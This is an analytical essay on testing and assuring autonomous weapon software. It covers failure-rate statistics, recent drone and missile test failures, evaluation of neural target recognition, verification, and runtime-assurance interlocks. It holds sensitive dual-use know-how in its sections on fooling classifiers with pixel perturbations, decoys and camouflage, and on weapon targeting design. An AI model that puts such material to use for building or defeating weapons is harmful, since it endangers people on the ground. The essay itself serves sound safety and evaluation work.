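In the early 1990s Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA argued that no practical amount of testing could show that life-critical software met the failure rates people wanted. Designers of airliner controls aimed for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. By the rule above, showing this takes 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, which is about 342,000 years on one computer or 342 years on a thousand.

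They also considered a popular way around the problem, in which separate teams write versions of a program and the versions vote. If each of two programs fails once in 1,000 uses and the failures are independent, both will fail together once in a million. But if a tenth of each program's failures come from a difficulty that affects both on the same input, they will fail together about once in 10,000. Finding out which figure is right would take about as many trials as measuring the combined failure rate directly.

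Many weapons do not need a failure rate as low as one in a billion. For a gun that will be used in 50 engagements over its life, failing to fire in 1 of 1,000 may be acceptable, and 2,995 trials can support that rate. Firing without consent is harder to rule out, because it could happen during any hour the turret is loaded. A hundred turrets kept loaded all year accumulate 876,000 hours. At one unwanted firing per million hours, the army should expect almost one a year, and ruling out that rate would take 3 million hours of testing.

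Weapon engineers already accept that they cannot measure such rates directly. Sparrow and colleagues note that the armed forces put explosives into service after analysis estimates the chance of a catastrophic failure at below 1 in a million or 1 in 10 million, although nobody could run enough tests to confirm that figure. The usual answer to Butler and Finelli is therefore to combine testing with other evidence.

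Simulation can provide enough test runs to measure rare failures. A team that runs 3 million simulated engagements without a failure has shown a failure rate below 1 in a million, but only in simulation. Suppose 1 real engagement in 500 involves a kind of dust that the simulation lacks, and the software fails in half of those. The real failure rate is then 1 in 1,000, and more runs of the same simulation will not reveal it.

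Evidence gathered before testing can reduce the number of trials needed. Suppose reviews and proofs persuade the turret team that there is a 90 per cent chance the software is free of a certain fault, and a 10 per cent chance that it has the fault and fails in 1 engagement in 1,000. Each successful trial makes the fault a little less likely. After 747 successes in a row, its probability drops below 5 per cent. A sceptic who began with even odds would need 2,943 successes to reach the same point, almost as many as someone using the simple rule. Because the reduction depends on the team's initial judgement, the team has to be able to defend that judgement.

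Restricting a weapon's permitted uses reduces what testers have to prove. The Department of Defense recommends certifying autonomous systems task by task, much as a human operator earns qualifications in stages. Officials might approve the turret for an empty desert road in clear weather but not for a crowded border crossing. Testers could then cover the permitted conditions more thoroughly, and the turret would have fewer chances to fail because it would engage less often. These benefits last only while commanders respect the limit. As an example of a changing mission, the guidebook cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings, which crews learned to use against moving vehicles.

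These answers do not refute Butler and Finelli, because each reduces the number of trials needed by relying on an assumption that must itself be defended. The assumption may be about the simulation, the earlier evidence or the behaviour of commanders.

### The Pentagon's 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense set out its current approach in the September 2025 guidebook, which is advisory and written mainly for the government's own test teams. The binding rule is in Directive 3000.09, which requires realistic testing of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, including a search for unexpected behaviour.

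The guidebook mainly recommends alternating cheap and expensive tests. Testers start with one component, such as target detection and the camera that supplies it. If the two kinds of test give consistent results, they add more components or harder conditions and test again. They then combine the results with evidence from analysis and proof in an assurance case, because no one method provides enough evidence.

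The guidebook covers systems that act physically and excludes decision aids that do not. A program that marks targets on a commander's screen would therefore fall outside its scope, although a wrong mark could also lead to someone's death.

The authors estimate that an autonomous system could easily meet billions to trillions of combinations of weather, terrain, bystanders and enemy action. They do not claim that their methods guarantee success, and they concede that complete testing before deployment is often impossible. Simulations may lack accurate data, and programme staff may not know which simulations already exist. Resources for recording how an autonomous system reaches its decisions are "lacking", although Sparrow and colleagues regard such recording as essential. Tools for comparing a machine with a trained human operator are still in development. The chapter on test resources contains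 only a sentence saying that it will be published separately.

For most methods, the guidebook lists benefits and costs but gives no measurements of how many faults the method finds. A test team can use it to decide which methods to consider, but has little basis for deciding how much of each test to run.

### Failures in recent weapon tests

Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 describe software and autonomy failing when separate parts first had to work together. Most come from journalists citing unnamed sources, and many concern the vehicles' movements rather than their weapons.

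In May 2025 more than a dozen uncrewed boats running Anduril's Lattice software stopped during a US Navy exercise, according to The Daily Upside's *Defense Darling Anduril Grapples with Military Tech Glitches*, which summarises The Wall Street Journal's *‘We Do Fail … a Lot’* (2025). A longer extract in Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a critical blog post, adds that the Navy was trying to launch 30 boats. The boats that stopped had rejected their inputs and automatically gone idle, making them a potential hazard to other vessels, and crews were still towing them ashore at nine the next morning. Software commonly stops when it cannot accept an instruction, but a stationary boat among moving ones is not safe. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely.

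Two other Navy tests went wrong in mid-2025. *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*, a Reuters report carried by TRT World, describes a drone boat that stalled off California. While officials tried to fix a software fault, a second drone boat struck the stalled boat and vaulted over its deck. A few weeks earlier, another autonomous vessel had suddenly accelerated while a support boat was towing it. The support boat capsized and threw its captain into the water. He declined medical attention.

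A person with direct knowledge of the two accidents blamed software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' own systems and autonomy software from another supplier. If so, the accidents were partly due to interface faults, which engineers can look for by connecting the real computers ashore and interrupting the messages between them. But this account comes from one anonymous source, and neither the Navy nor the boats' makers would comment.

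The Daily Upside reports that Anduril's Altius drones crashed twice during US Air Force tests in November 2025, but does not explain why. According to DroneXL (2025), a company spokesperson called the incidents Reuters had documented "isolated examples" across hundreds of tests. The company also described failures as an unavoidable part of development. That is fair, since tests that never produce a failure are probably too easy. However, hundreds of tests are weak evidence of reliability. Even 500 tests with no failures would put the upper bound on the failure rate at 0.6 per cent, or 6 failures in 1,000 uses.

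Official results are more systematic but do not always identify a cause. FlightGlobal, citing DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), reports that only one of three tests of the AARGM-ER, a new radar-seeking missile, succeeded that year. In one of the other two, range safety staff ended the missile's flight after its release. FlightGlobal does not say whether software was responsible. Three tests are also too few to estimate the success rate precisely. If they were comparable, one success is consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 1 to 91 per cent.

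The Next Generation Jammer disrupts enemy radar and does not fire anything. In its report for the 2024 fiscal year, DOT&E found that the jammer's remaining reliability problems mainly involved software, according to Defense Daily's *Pentagon Weapons Tester Says Next-Gen Jammer Issues Now Software Related*. The office could not yet draw firm conclusions about whether the jammer was effective.

Testers also lack the equipment they need for some weapons. DOT&E remains concerned about the F-35 fighter's Block 4 upgrade because too few of the aircraft set aside for operational testing have both the right hardware and the instruments to record how their sensors and weapons work together. Without those instruments, testers may see that a missile missed but not which part of the system caused the miss.

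## Testing target recognition that was learned from data

Suppose the turret team wants its software to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. Developers usually use a neural network for this, a program that learns the distinction from labelled photographs. A hand-written rule such as "a tank has tracks and a long barrel" would have to define a barrel in terms of the grid of brightness values that the camera supplies. Nobody knows how to do that in a way that still works when the tank is in fog, seen from behind or under a tarpaulin.

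A network passes the brightness values through many layers of simple arithmetic. In a common design, each layer multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the results and replaces negative totals with zero. The last layer produces a score for each label, and the software picks the label with the highest score. During training, another program compares the network's answers with the correct labels and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many adjustments, the network labels most of the training photographs correctly, but no single weight represents a feature such as a barrel or a track.

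### Why code checks find so little

No line of code in a trained target recognition network defines what a tank is, so engineers have no complete specification to check the program against. A reviewer would find ordinary, correct multiplication and addition. Testing the program on a single photograph could execute almost every line, so structural coverage would look excellent. A proof could show that the program does its arithmetic correctly, even though the network may have learned the wrong thing.

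The Department of Defense gives the example of a driverless vehicle that stops whenever its camera detects a certain shade of red, because its network has learned to rely on the colour of stop signs. Similarly, if most of the tanks in the turret's training photographs stood in mud and most of the lorries on tarmac, its network may have learned to identify tanks by the mud.

According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), initial guidance on learned software from European and American aviation regulators emphasises verification against a formal specification, numerical bounds on how well the software generalises, and evidence of stable behaviour across all its intended conditions. A target classifier has no complete specification, so most of the evidence has to come from testing it on examples.

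### Held-out images

The basic test uses images the network has never processed. The Department of Defense advises developers to divide their images into a training set, a validation set for tuning, and an independent test set for measuring performance.

Dividing images carelessly between training and testing can make the test too easy. Ten seconds of video of one lorry, at 30 frames a second, gives 300 nearly identical pictures. If a program divides them at random, the network is tested on near-copies of its training pictures. Testers can avoid this by keeping whole vehicles, places or days out of the training set. *YOLOatr* (2025), a study of military vehicles in infrared images, distinguishes tests at the same distances as the training images from tests at distances that developers kept out of training.

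The test set also needs enough images of each type. *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification* (van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues, 2025) used about 50 photographs of each of 18 vehicle types, collected by the Dutch research organisation TNO, which left about 30 of each for testing. By the arithmetic for failure-free trials, a network that made no mistakes on 30 pictures of one type could still fail on almost 10 per cent of similar pictures.

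### How the mix of vehicles changes the answer

Suppose the turret's classifier does well on its test set, recognising 95 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flagging 2 per cent of civilian ones. On an ordinary day 1,000 vehicles pass the gate, of which 20 are military. At those rates, the classifier flags an average of 20 × 0.95 = 19 military vehicles and 980 × 0.02 = 19.6 civilian ones, so about half of its alarms are false.

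The table keeps the same classifier and changes only the traffic.

| Military vehicles per 1,000 | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are false |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 475 | 10 | 2% |
| 200 | 190 | 16 | 8% |
| 20 | 19 | 19.6 | 51% |
| 2 | 1.9 | 20 | 91% |

The first row resembles a test set with equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles. Commanders who saw only that result might expect 98 per cent of alarms to be correct. The second and third rows could describe the same road before and after an armoured column withdraws and civilians return. The share of alarms that are false rises from 8 to 51 per cent, although the software is the same.

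To reduce that share to 10 per cent when 20 of 1,000 vehicles are military, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 2 of the 980 civilian vehicles, or roughly 0.2 per cent. Showing that the error rate is below this level would take about 1,500 independent civilian examples with no errors.

### Tests by condition

The classifier's own rates, held constant so far, also vary with weather, range, viewing angle and camouflage. An average can hide this variation. A network that is right on 98 per cent of 900 clear pictures and 40 per cent of 100 foggy ones still has an overall accuracy of 92 per cent. Testers therefore need to report results for each condition separately.

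Several recent studies measured how far performance falls when the images change. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026) trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of uncamouflaged military vehicle, then tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles under branches, netting or multi-spectral camouflage, which mainly changes a vehicle's surface rather than its outline. In *Multiple Distribution Shift*, Ngu, Taparia and colleagues (2025) trained a detector on 1,000 simulated aerial images of a city in clear weather and tested it on three sets of 1,000 images that mixed rain, snow, fog, dust and falling leaves. *WiSE-OD* (2025) compared detectors on thermal images before and after adding noise, blur or weather effects. Van Woerden's team covered parts of its photographs with artificial rain, snow or solid bars.

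| Study | Measure | Ordinary images | Changed images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stein and colleagues | Mean average precision | 86.6 | 56.8 with camouflage |
| Ngu and colleagues | F1 score | 0.68 | 0.31, 0.15 and 0.41 in mixed weather |
| *WiSE-OD*, one detector | Detection score | 77.6 | 28.1 with noise, 7.9 with snow |
| van Woerden and colleagues, one network | Accuracy | 81% | About 59% with bars and 21% with rain, each covering some 80% of the picture |

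The rows use different measures, so the numbers can be compared only within a row. Mean average precision measures how accurately a detector names objects and fits boxes around them, with a perfect score of 100. F1 combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of objects found, with a perfect score of 1. Neither score is the percentage of vehicles recognised, so neither can be used directly in the calculation of false alarms.

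In Stein's study, branches lowered the detector's score the most, to 54.1. Adding artificial camouflage to some of the training pictures with image-editing software raised the overall score from 56.8 to 69.9, which recovered less than half of the loss. Simply drawing black bars across the pictures raised it to 62.6. The team tested only one detector, mostly on close-up photographs taken from the ground, so the results may not apply to a drone looking down from a distance.

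Extra training can also improve accuracy on clear pictures while barely helping in bad conditions. Van Woerden and colleagues took a network that already matched pictures with words and trained a new final layer on their military vehicles. Accuracy on clear pictures rose from 55.6 to 88.0 per cent. The robustness score for snow, which is the average accuracy across all amounts of snow divided by the accuracy on clear pictures, fell from 54 to 36 per cent. Multiplying each score by the matching accuracy on clear pictures gives an average accuracy in snow of about 30 per cent before the extra training and 32 per cent after. They simulated the snow crudely, with small grey dots.

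A larger study, *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues, 2026), used 3,316 frames of real military footage to test eight families of detectors developed on civilian images. Only the project's partners had access to the frames, so no public model could have trained on them. The best detector reached an average precision of 29.3 per cent, even though a box had to overlap the object by only half to count as correct. For small objects seen from the air, less than about 32 pixels across, no detector exceeded 10 per cent on a stricter measure.

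Some of that loss would matter little in practice, since a detector could score lower for drawing a box that left out a tank's barrel. But the test was easier than a weapon's task because it counted tanks, cars and vans as one class, "vehicle", so it did not measure whether a detector could tell a tank from a van. The team concluded that training on military images was still necessary, but the test does not show how well the same detectors would do after that training.

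Extra training on civilian drone footage raised the best detector's score on aerial images from 18.7 to 25.8 per cent, but reduced its score on images taken from the ground from 29.7 to 21.9 per cent.

A change of location alone can make a recognition system perform worse. Fang, Jeon and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision*, attribute such losses to differences in roads, vehicles, lighting and camera angle. Adding generated images of the new region improved results by 4 to 23 per cent over training only on the original region. Recognition from radar images has a similar problem. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) notes that radar images also change with the sensor, its resolution and the viewing angle, and that simulated images differ from real ones.

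Conditions and the mix of vehicles can change at the same time. Suppose snow reduces the turret's recognition rate to 60 per cent and raises its false alarm rate to 5 per cent. If 20 of 1,000 vehicles were military, the turret would flag 12 correctly and 49 wrongly, so about four in five alarms would be false.

### Confidence and unfamiliar images

Most classifiers attach a confidence to each label. The confidence is calibrated if labels with 90 per cent confidence are right 90 per cent of the time. To check this, testers might gather 200 labels with about that confidence and count the correct ones. If 150 are right instead of 180, the classifier is overconfident and engineers can rescale its confidence values.

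Calibration holds only for the mix of vehicles and the conditions in which engineers measured it. In a test set that is half military, 98 per cent of the turret classifier's alarms are correct, so a calibrated display would show an average confidence of 98 per cent for them. At the gate, where only 20 vehicles in 1,000 are military, the same display would show the same confidence, but about half the alarms would be wrong.

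Engineers can also try to detect images that differ from the training set. One method records the values inside the network for each training image and gives a warning when a new image produces values far from all of them. Engineers have to choose the distance that triggers a warning. If they set it too low, the method will give warnings about ordinary lorries, but setting it too high means it will miss unfamiliar vehicles.

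Testers can measure how well a classifier flags unfamiliar objects by leaving some vehicle types out of training and counting the warnings they cause. In *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025), researchers trained classifiers on simulated radar images of ten kinds of target and tested them on a graded set: measured images, images from a higher angle, which shortens the targets' shadows, and 7,200 images of random noise. Rejecting noise is the easiest part of such a test, and much easier than rejecting an unfamiliar lorry that resembles a known missile launcher.

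A group of images can reveal a change in conditions that a single image cannot. If a detector normally gives warnings on 5 images in 100 and then on 30 in 100, conditions have probably changed. *Distribution Shift Detection in Remote Sensing Imagery using Machine Learning Models* (2026) examines this kind of monitoring for drones. It measures delay as well as accuracy, because a drone has limited computing power and may need an answer quickly.

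Even a reliable warning that a detection is wrong cannot recover objects the network missed. Ngu and colleagues added rules to discard detections that were probably wrong, for example where a pedestrian overlapped a vehicle. On their first mixed-weather set, this raised the share of detections that were correct from 35 to 62 per cent, but the share of objects found fell slightly, from 27 to 25 per cent.

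### Searching for images that fool the network

Testers can begin adversarial testing of a classifier by altering the pixels of an image. If they have the classifier's weights, a program can calculate whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would raise the score for "civilian". The program changes each pixel slightly in the direction that raises the score, and repeats this until the label changes. The altered image may look the same to a person.

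An enemy can rarely alter the pixels in a weapon's camera image directly, so testers should also try physical deceptions such as painted patterns, netting or a plywood tank. A pattern that fools the software in one photograph may fail when the vehicle turns or the light changes. If testers don't find a way to fool the software, another search might still find one.

### What a mathematical bound proves

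A mathematical bound can rule out every small change of a given kind, including changes nobody has tried. For one image and one limit *e*, the usual claim is:

```
For every image in which no brightness value differs
from the original by more than e,
the network gives the same label as for the original.
```

A toy network with two pixels, *p* and *q*, shows how a tool can prove this:

```
a = max(0, 2p - q)
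b = max(0, p + q - 0.5)
margin = a - b      (above zero means "military")
```

For *p* = 0.6 and *q* = 0.3, *a* is 0.9, *b* is 0.4 and the margin is 0.5, so the label is "military". If each pixel can vary by up to 0.05, *a* stays between 0.75 and 1.05, and *b* between 0.3 and 0.5. The margin is then at least 0.75 − 0.5 = 0.25, which proves that no change within the limit can alter the label.

If the pixels can vary by 0.12, *a* could be as low as 0.54 and *b* as high as 0.64. The calculated lower bound on *a* − *b* is therefore −0.10, and the proof fails. The label is still safe, because *a* and *b* never reach those values for the same pair of pixels, and the true minimum is 0.14. A tool can get a tighter bound by dividing the range into smaller pieces and calculating a bound for each, but the number of pieces can grow very quickly.

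*Bounding the Black Box* (2026) explains that the general problem is NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly as networks grow. It puts the practical limit at a few thousand artificial neurons, the units that do the network's arithmetic. That limit may be too low for methods that accept approximate bounds. The benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) include VGG-16, a much larger image classifier. Even so, that paper describes neural network verification as an open problem.

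Target detectors are even harder to verify, because a full guarantee has to cover the position of the bounding box as well as the label. According to *LipSSD* (2026), formal verification does not yet work for large detection models. Verification tools also need the network's weights, which a supplier may refuse to provide. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports errors in the design and code of earlier verification tools.

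A successful proof of this kind covers only one image and small changes to it. Suppose the proof allows each pixel to change by at most 2 on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. When a tank turns a few degrees, a pixel that showed its dark hull may show pale sky and change by 140. The proof does not cover the new picture, or a picture of a vehicle type that was not in the training set. Testers could prove the same property for 10,000 photographs and still not know whether the system would correctly identify a new type of lorry.

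The proof also does not show that the original label was right. If the network labels a school bus as military, a proof around that picture guarantees that the network will make the same mistake on every nearly identical picture. Deliberate decoys make the problem worse, because if a decoy's picture falls within the limit around a picture of a real tank, the proof guarantees that the network will label the decoy a tank.

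Proofs are more useful where each input has a clear meaning, because engineers can then write the conditions of a rule as ranges of input values. No range of pixel values defines a tank, so they cannot write "if the vehicle is a tank" this way. *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* describes how researchers proved ten properties of early neural networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The networks' inputs are quantities such as the distance and direction of another aircraft, so engineers can write a rule like "if an aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching, advise a manoeuvre" and check it over a whole range of situations.

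### Terminal guidance on drones in Ukraine

The largest current use of learned targeting is probably on Ukrainian drones, usually for a narrow task. According to a ministry's account in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long range drone strike system* (2026), the drone's computer takes over from manual guidance for the final approach, analysing live video to identify military equipment and correct the drone's course. *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (Litnarovych, 2026) puts this phase at the last several hundred metres. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* says such systems typically do not find, select and engage targets entirely by themselves.

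Once the pilot has chosen a vehicle, the software only has to follow it and doesn't need to know whether it is a tank or a tractor. If the software chooses the vehicle itself, testers also need to measure how often it chooses wrongly.

The scale of use is better documented than the accuracy. A defence source told Janes (2026) that Ukraine had used more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions against targets inside Russia in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. Janes' reference guide describes the Hornet as able to detect, track and engage targets autonomously. Neither the number used nor this description of what the weapon is meant to do shows how often it hit the right target.

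Published estimates of accuracy are difficult to reconcile. Breaking Defense (2025) reported that AI-assisted drones were three or four times as likely to hit as remotely controlled ones. In 2024 an unnamed Ukrainian official put the hit rate of manually controlled drones at 30 to 50 per cent, according to GZERO Media's *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia*. Multiplying those rates by three or four gives 90 to 200 per cent, but a hit rate cannot exceed 100 per cent. A fourfold improvement is possible only where manually controlled drones do much worse, for instance under heavy jamming.

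Such an improvement can come from more drones getting past jamming, without better recognition. Suppose jamming stops 70 of 100 manually piloted drones, and 20 of the other 30 hit something. With terminal guidance, 90 of 100 reach the target area and 60 hit something. Hits triple because three times as many drones arrive, but the share of arriving drones that hit something is still two-thirds.

Pilots' accounts differ as well. The Gaze's *AI Targeting Systems Boost Accuracy of Ukrainian Frontline Drones* reports that one pilot told Reuters he had hit what appeared to be a Russian tank about 20 kilometres away and could not have done so without AI assistance. Another, whose unit had tested AI targeting, told Euromaidan Press that it was "raw, unfinished tech" and handled moving vehicles badly on rough ground. These are individual experiences with different systems. No independent trial of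 how often the drones attack the wrong object seems to be public.

### Could software still do better than a person?

Branches hide a tank from soldiers as well as from software, so poor results under camouflage do not show that a person would do better. Stein's study, for example, did not compare the software with people. Software can also examine every frame from several cameras at once, and it does not tire. Ramos's men fired at the wrong location after twenty hours of fighting, when people are least able to judge an unclear picture.

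Suppose a rested observer recognises 90 per cent of military vehicles and wrongly flags 1 per cent of civilian ones, and that after a long night the rates are 80 and 4 per cent. Among 1,000 vehicles, 20 of them military, the rested observer finds 18 of the military vehicles and raises about 10 false alarms, while the tired one finds 16 and raises 39. In clear weather, the turret's classifier finds 19 and raises about 20, so it does better than the tired observer on both measures. Compared with the rested observer, it finds one more military vehicle but raises ten more false alarms. In the snow example, it finds 12 and raises 49, which is worse than either observer, but a fair comparison would also need the observers' results in snow.

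To determine whether people or software recognize targets better, testers would have to give both the same scenes and the same time to answer, then check their answers against independently confirmed identifications. The scenes would need to include new vehicle types, decoys and bad weather, and testers would need to count missed military vehicles separately from civilian vehicles flagged by mistake. The people should be real operators, tested at realistic points in a shift. They should also have the other information they would have in the field, such as radio reports, since showing them only a still photograph removes one of their main advantages.

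The comparison would need about 3,800 civilian vehicles for each side to have an 80 per cent chance of distinguishing a false alarm rate of 2 per cent from one of 3 per cent. At the gate's usual mix, those would come with only 78 military vehicles, so a measured recognition rate of 95 per cent would be uncertain by about 5 percentage points either way. Testers could add more military vehicles, but observers who expect frequent targets may behave differently from those who wait hours for one. If the software processes each picture separately, earlier pictures do not affect its answers, so testers can safely add military vehicles to its trials. The human observers need at least some trials with long, uneventful watches.

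## Interlocks and monitors that stop a faulty weapon

Some faults get through review, proof and testing, and a learned classifier can be wrong even when its code is correct. Designers therefore add protections that limit what the weapon can do, regardless of the commands its main software sends.

### Interlocks on the turret

The gate turret's arming relay is an interlock, but a short circuit that feeds the firing mechanism directly would bypass it. Designers can add a second switch on the return wire, so a single short circuit no longer completes the path. They can also build a firing circuit that responds only to a rapidly alternating signal, because a stray wire usually supplies a steady current. Running the arming and firing wires through separate cables keeps one damaged cable from affecting both.

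A hot barrel can ignite a round without any electric current, so none of these measures prevents it. The protection is to keep the barrel pointing somewhere harmless. A steel block can stop the gun from turning too far, as the end-stops should have done at Lohatlha, and it needs no power or software. But the block is part of the gun's mount, so it suits protecting things that travel with the gun, such as a ship's mast or a driver's cab. If the turret were on a lorry, protecting a nearby village would require a no-fire sector in software, recalculated each time the lorry parked. An error of 3 degrees in the lorry's heading would shift the edge of that sector by 26 metres at a range of 500 metres.

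An interlock can also stop a gun from firing when it needs to. Haugh and colleagues give "the weapon cannot fire while turret is still rotating" as an example of a property engineers might prove. That rule would suit a gun that shoots at stationary targets, but it would stop a gun from firing while it turns to follow a crossing missile.

Other interlocks limit the harm a mistake can do. When the turret's marker jumped to the farmer mid-burst, the gun fired 15 rounds before the operator could stop it. A counter that allowed ten rounds per trigger press would have reduced that number but would not have saved him.

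Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to complete engagements within a time frame and area consistent with the commander's intentions. A weapon that cannot do so must end the engagement or request further input from the operator. An area limit works only if the weapon can measure its own position. If a loitering munition loses satellite navigation and its position error grows by 1 metre a second, it could be 600 metres from its calculated position after ten minutes. By then, its software should keep the calculated position at least 600 metres inside every edge of the permitted area.

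### Fuzes, self-destruction and deactivation

A fuze prevents a warhead from detonating until it detects the conditions of a real launch. It usually needs two different signs that are unlikely to occur together in a handling accident, such as the hard acceleration and rapid spin of a shell leaving a gun. A missile's fuze might require an acceleration of at least 50 metres per second squared for two seconds, by which time the missile has travelled at least 100 metres from its crew. A missile that falls off a lorry undergoes a much greater acceleration when it hits the ground, but only for milliseconds. The fuze protects the people who handle and launch the weapon, but not someone the software has targeted by mistake.

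Some weapons shut themselves down after launch. In October 1944 the American submarine *Tang* sank when one of its own torpedoes circled back and hit it. A torpedo can guard against this by comparing its course with the launch direction and stopping its motor if it has turned too far.

A weapon that waits for a target needs a time limit. A 1996 international protocol on landmines requires at least 90 per cent of anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery to destroy themselves within 30 days. As a backup, the mines must also become inoperable, for instance when a battery runs down, so that no more than 1 in 1,000 of those scattered still works after 120 days. The backup is valuable because it needs no action from the mine's electronics, although a deactivated mine still contains explosive.

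### How runtime assurance works

An interlock checks a fixed condition. Runtime assurance predicts where a moving system is heading and intervenes before it gets there. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe an arrangement that engineers call the Simplex architecture. On the turret, it would work as follows:

1. The main controller, which may be too complex to verify, proposes a command, such as turning right at 60 degrees a second.
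2. A simple monitor measures the gun's position and speed. It calculates whether the gun could still stop in time if the command went ahead until the next check.
3. If it could, a switch passes the command through unchanged.
4. If it could not, the switch disconnects the main controller and connects a fallback controller, which only applies the brake.
5. The fallback keeps control until a release condition holds.

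The monitor has to check whether the gun can still stop in time, because a gun outside the forbidden area may already be moving too fast to avoid entering it. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car travelling at 100 miles an hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time.

If the switch returned control as soon as the danger passed, a faulty main controller would immediately drive the gun back towards the boundary, and the gun would jerk back and forth. A latched system avoids this by keeping the fallback active until, for example, an operator resets it.

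The monitor does not depend on how the main controller works, so it can be much smaller. Four people could review a 200-line monitor for the turret in 80 minutes, or about 5 person-hours, compared with 533 for the whole program. Retraining the classifier would not invalidate a proof about the monitor. Hobbs and colleagues nevertheless treat runtime assurance as adding to confidence in the main controller, not replacing it.

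The Department of Defense calls runtime assurance a deterministic "wrapper" around the autonomous software and recommends it partly because it lets testers try riskier manoeuvres. In its guidebook, the department also notes that runtime assurance makes the system more complex, requires extra computing, and adds a monitor that itself needs verification.

### A gun approaching a no-fire sector

A barracks stands east of the turret, so the team sets a no-fire sector that begins at a bearing of 90 degrees. The gun turns at up to 60 degrees per second, and its brake can slow it by 200 degrees per second every second. The brake takes hold 0.1 seconds after the barrel crosses the software's boundary. This delay includes the wait for the next check, the calculation and the brake's response.

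```
margin = speed x delay + speed^2 / (2 x braking rate)
       = 60 x 0.1      + 60^2 / (2 x 200)
       = 6             + 9
       = 15 degrees
```

The monitor must therefore act when the barrel reaches 75 degrees. The barrel begins to slow at 81 degrees and stops 0.3 seconds later at 90. If the monitor also cuts the firing current at 75 degrees, with the same delay, the last electrically fired round leaves before the barrel reaches 81 degrees. Braking is still necessary in case the current fails to switch off or a round ignites in the hot barrel.

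A fixed margin of 15 degrees would waste part of the gun's field of fire, because a slowly turning gun needs much less room. The monitor can instead recalculate the margin from the current speed, but it should allow for the possibility that a faulty controller could accelerate the gun as hard as the motor can during the 0.1-second delay. The last column is calculated for an acceleration of 200 degrees per second squared, up to the limit of 60 degrees per second.

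| Speed when the monitor acts (degrees a second) | Margin if speed stays constant until braking | Margin if the gun accelerates until braking |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.25° | 4.25° |
| 30 | 5.25° | 10.25° |
| 60 | 15° | 15° |

At 30 degrees a second, the safer calculation nearly doubles the margin, but the margin still depends on the brake. If wear reduced braking by a fifth, a gun turning at full speed would need 11.25 degrees to stop instead of 9 and would end up 2.25 degrees inside the sector. The team should use the worst braking it has measured and add an allowance for errors in the angle sensor. Each allowance makes the barracks safer but widens the strip the gun cannot defend.

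### Isolating the critical code

The calculation also fails if the monitor runs late. In the earlier timing example, the turret's software took 0.4 seconds per cycle when 30 people were in view. A monitor waiting for the same processor could take that long to act. The barrel would then travel 24 degrees before braking and another 9 while stopping, ending 18 degrees inside the sector. Giving the monitor its own small processor, or a guaranteed share of the main one, prevents a crowd from delaying the brake.

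Code isolation applies the same idea to memory and communication. If the camera software shares memory with the consent check, a fault that writes data in the wrong place could replace an expired consent with a fresh one. In an isolated design, the camera software can send the consent check only certain messages, and a separate mechanism such as the seL4 kernel blocks everything else.

Isolation also reduces the testing needed after an update. The Department of Defense advises developers to build critical and non-critical software on separate platforms, test changes to the critical part thoroughly, and use a shorter test for the rest. Isolation costs more at the start, and it is difficult to add to an old program because it requires a modular design. It cannot stop an isolated program from sending a correctly formatted message with the wrong content, such as a track number that has moved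 from the armed man to the farmer.

### Evidence from fighter aircraft

The best evidence for runtime assurance in military service comes from the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which the US Air Force began fitting to its F-16 fighters in 2014. It protects pilots, who take the place of the complex controller in this case. The system repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery and compares it with a stored map of the ground. If the path comes too close to the terrain, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at about five times the force of gravity.

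Weber (2024) reports in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* that pilots flying working aircraft into the ground account for 26 per cent of aircraft losses and 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes an early save by the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) during a steep dive to strafe a ground target.

Hobbs and colleagues describe another, in May 2016. A student turning at nearly 9g lost consciousness, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor shouted "two recover" three times over the radio. The system took control at about the third call and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The Air Force later released a video.

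Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* reports that the system has saved 12 F-16s and 13 pilots. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 11 aircraft and 12 pilots, and an earlier article from the laboratory gave 10 aircraft and 11 pilots, with the latest save in July 2020. The totals probably differ because the organisations compiled them at different times. Both organisations helped develop the system, so they have an interest in its success, but each save refers to a specific flight that others could investigate.

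The laboratory also states that Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of the F-16 deaths caused by flying into the ground. Twelve saves are too few to confirm that figure, because a single failure would lower the observed success rate to about 92 per cent.

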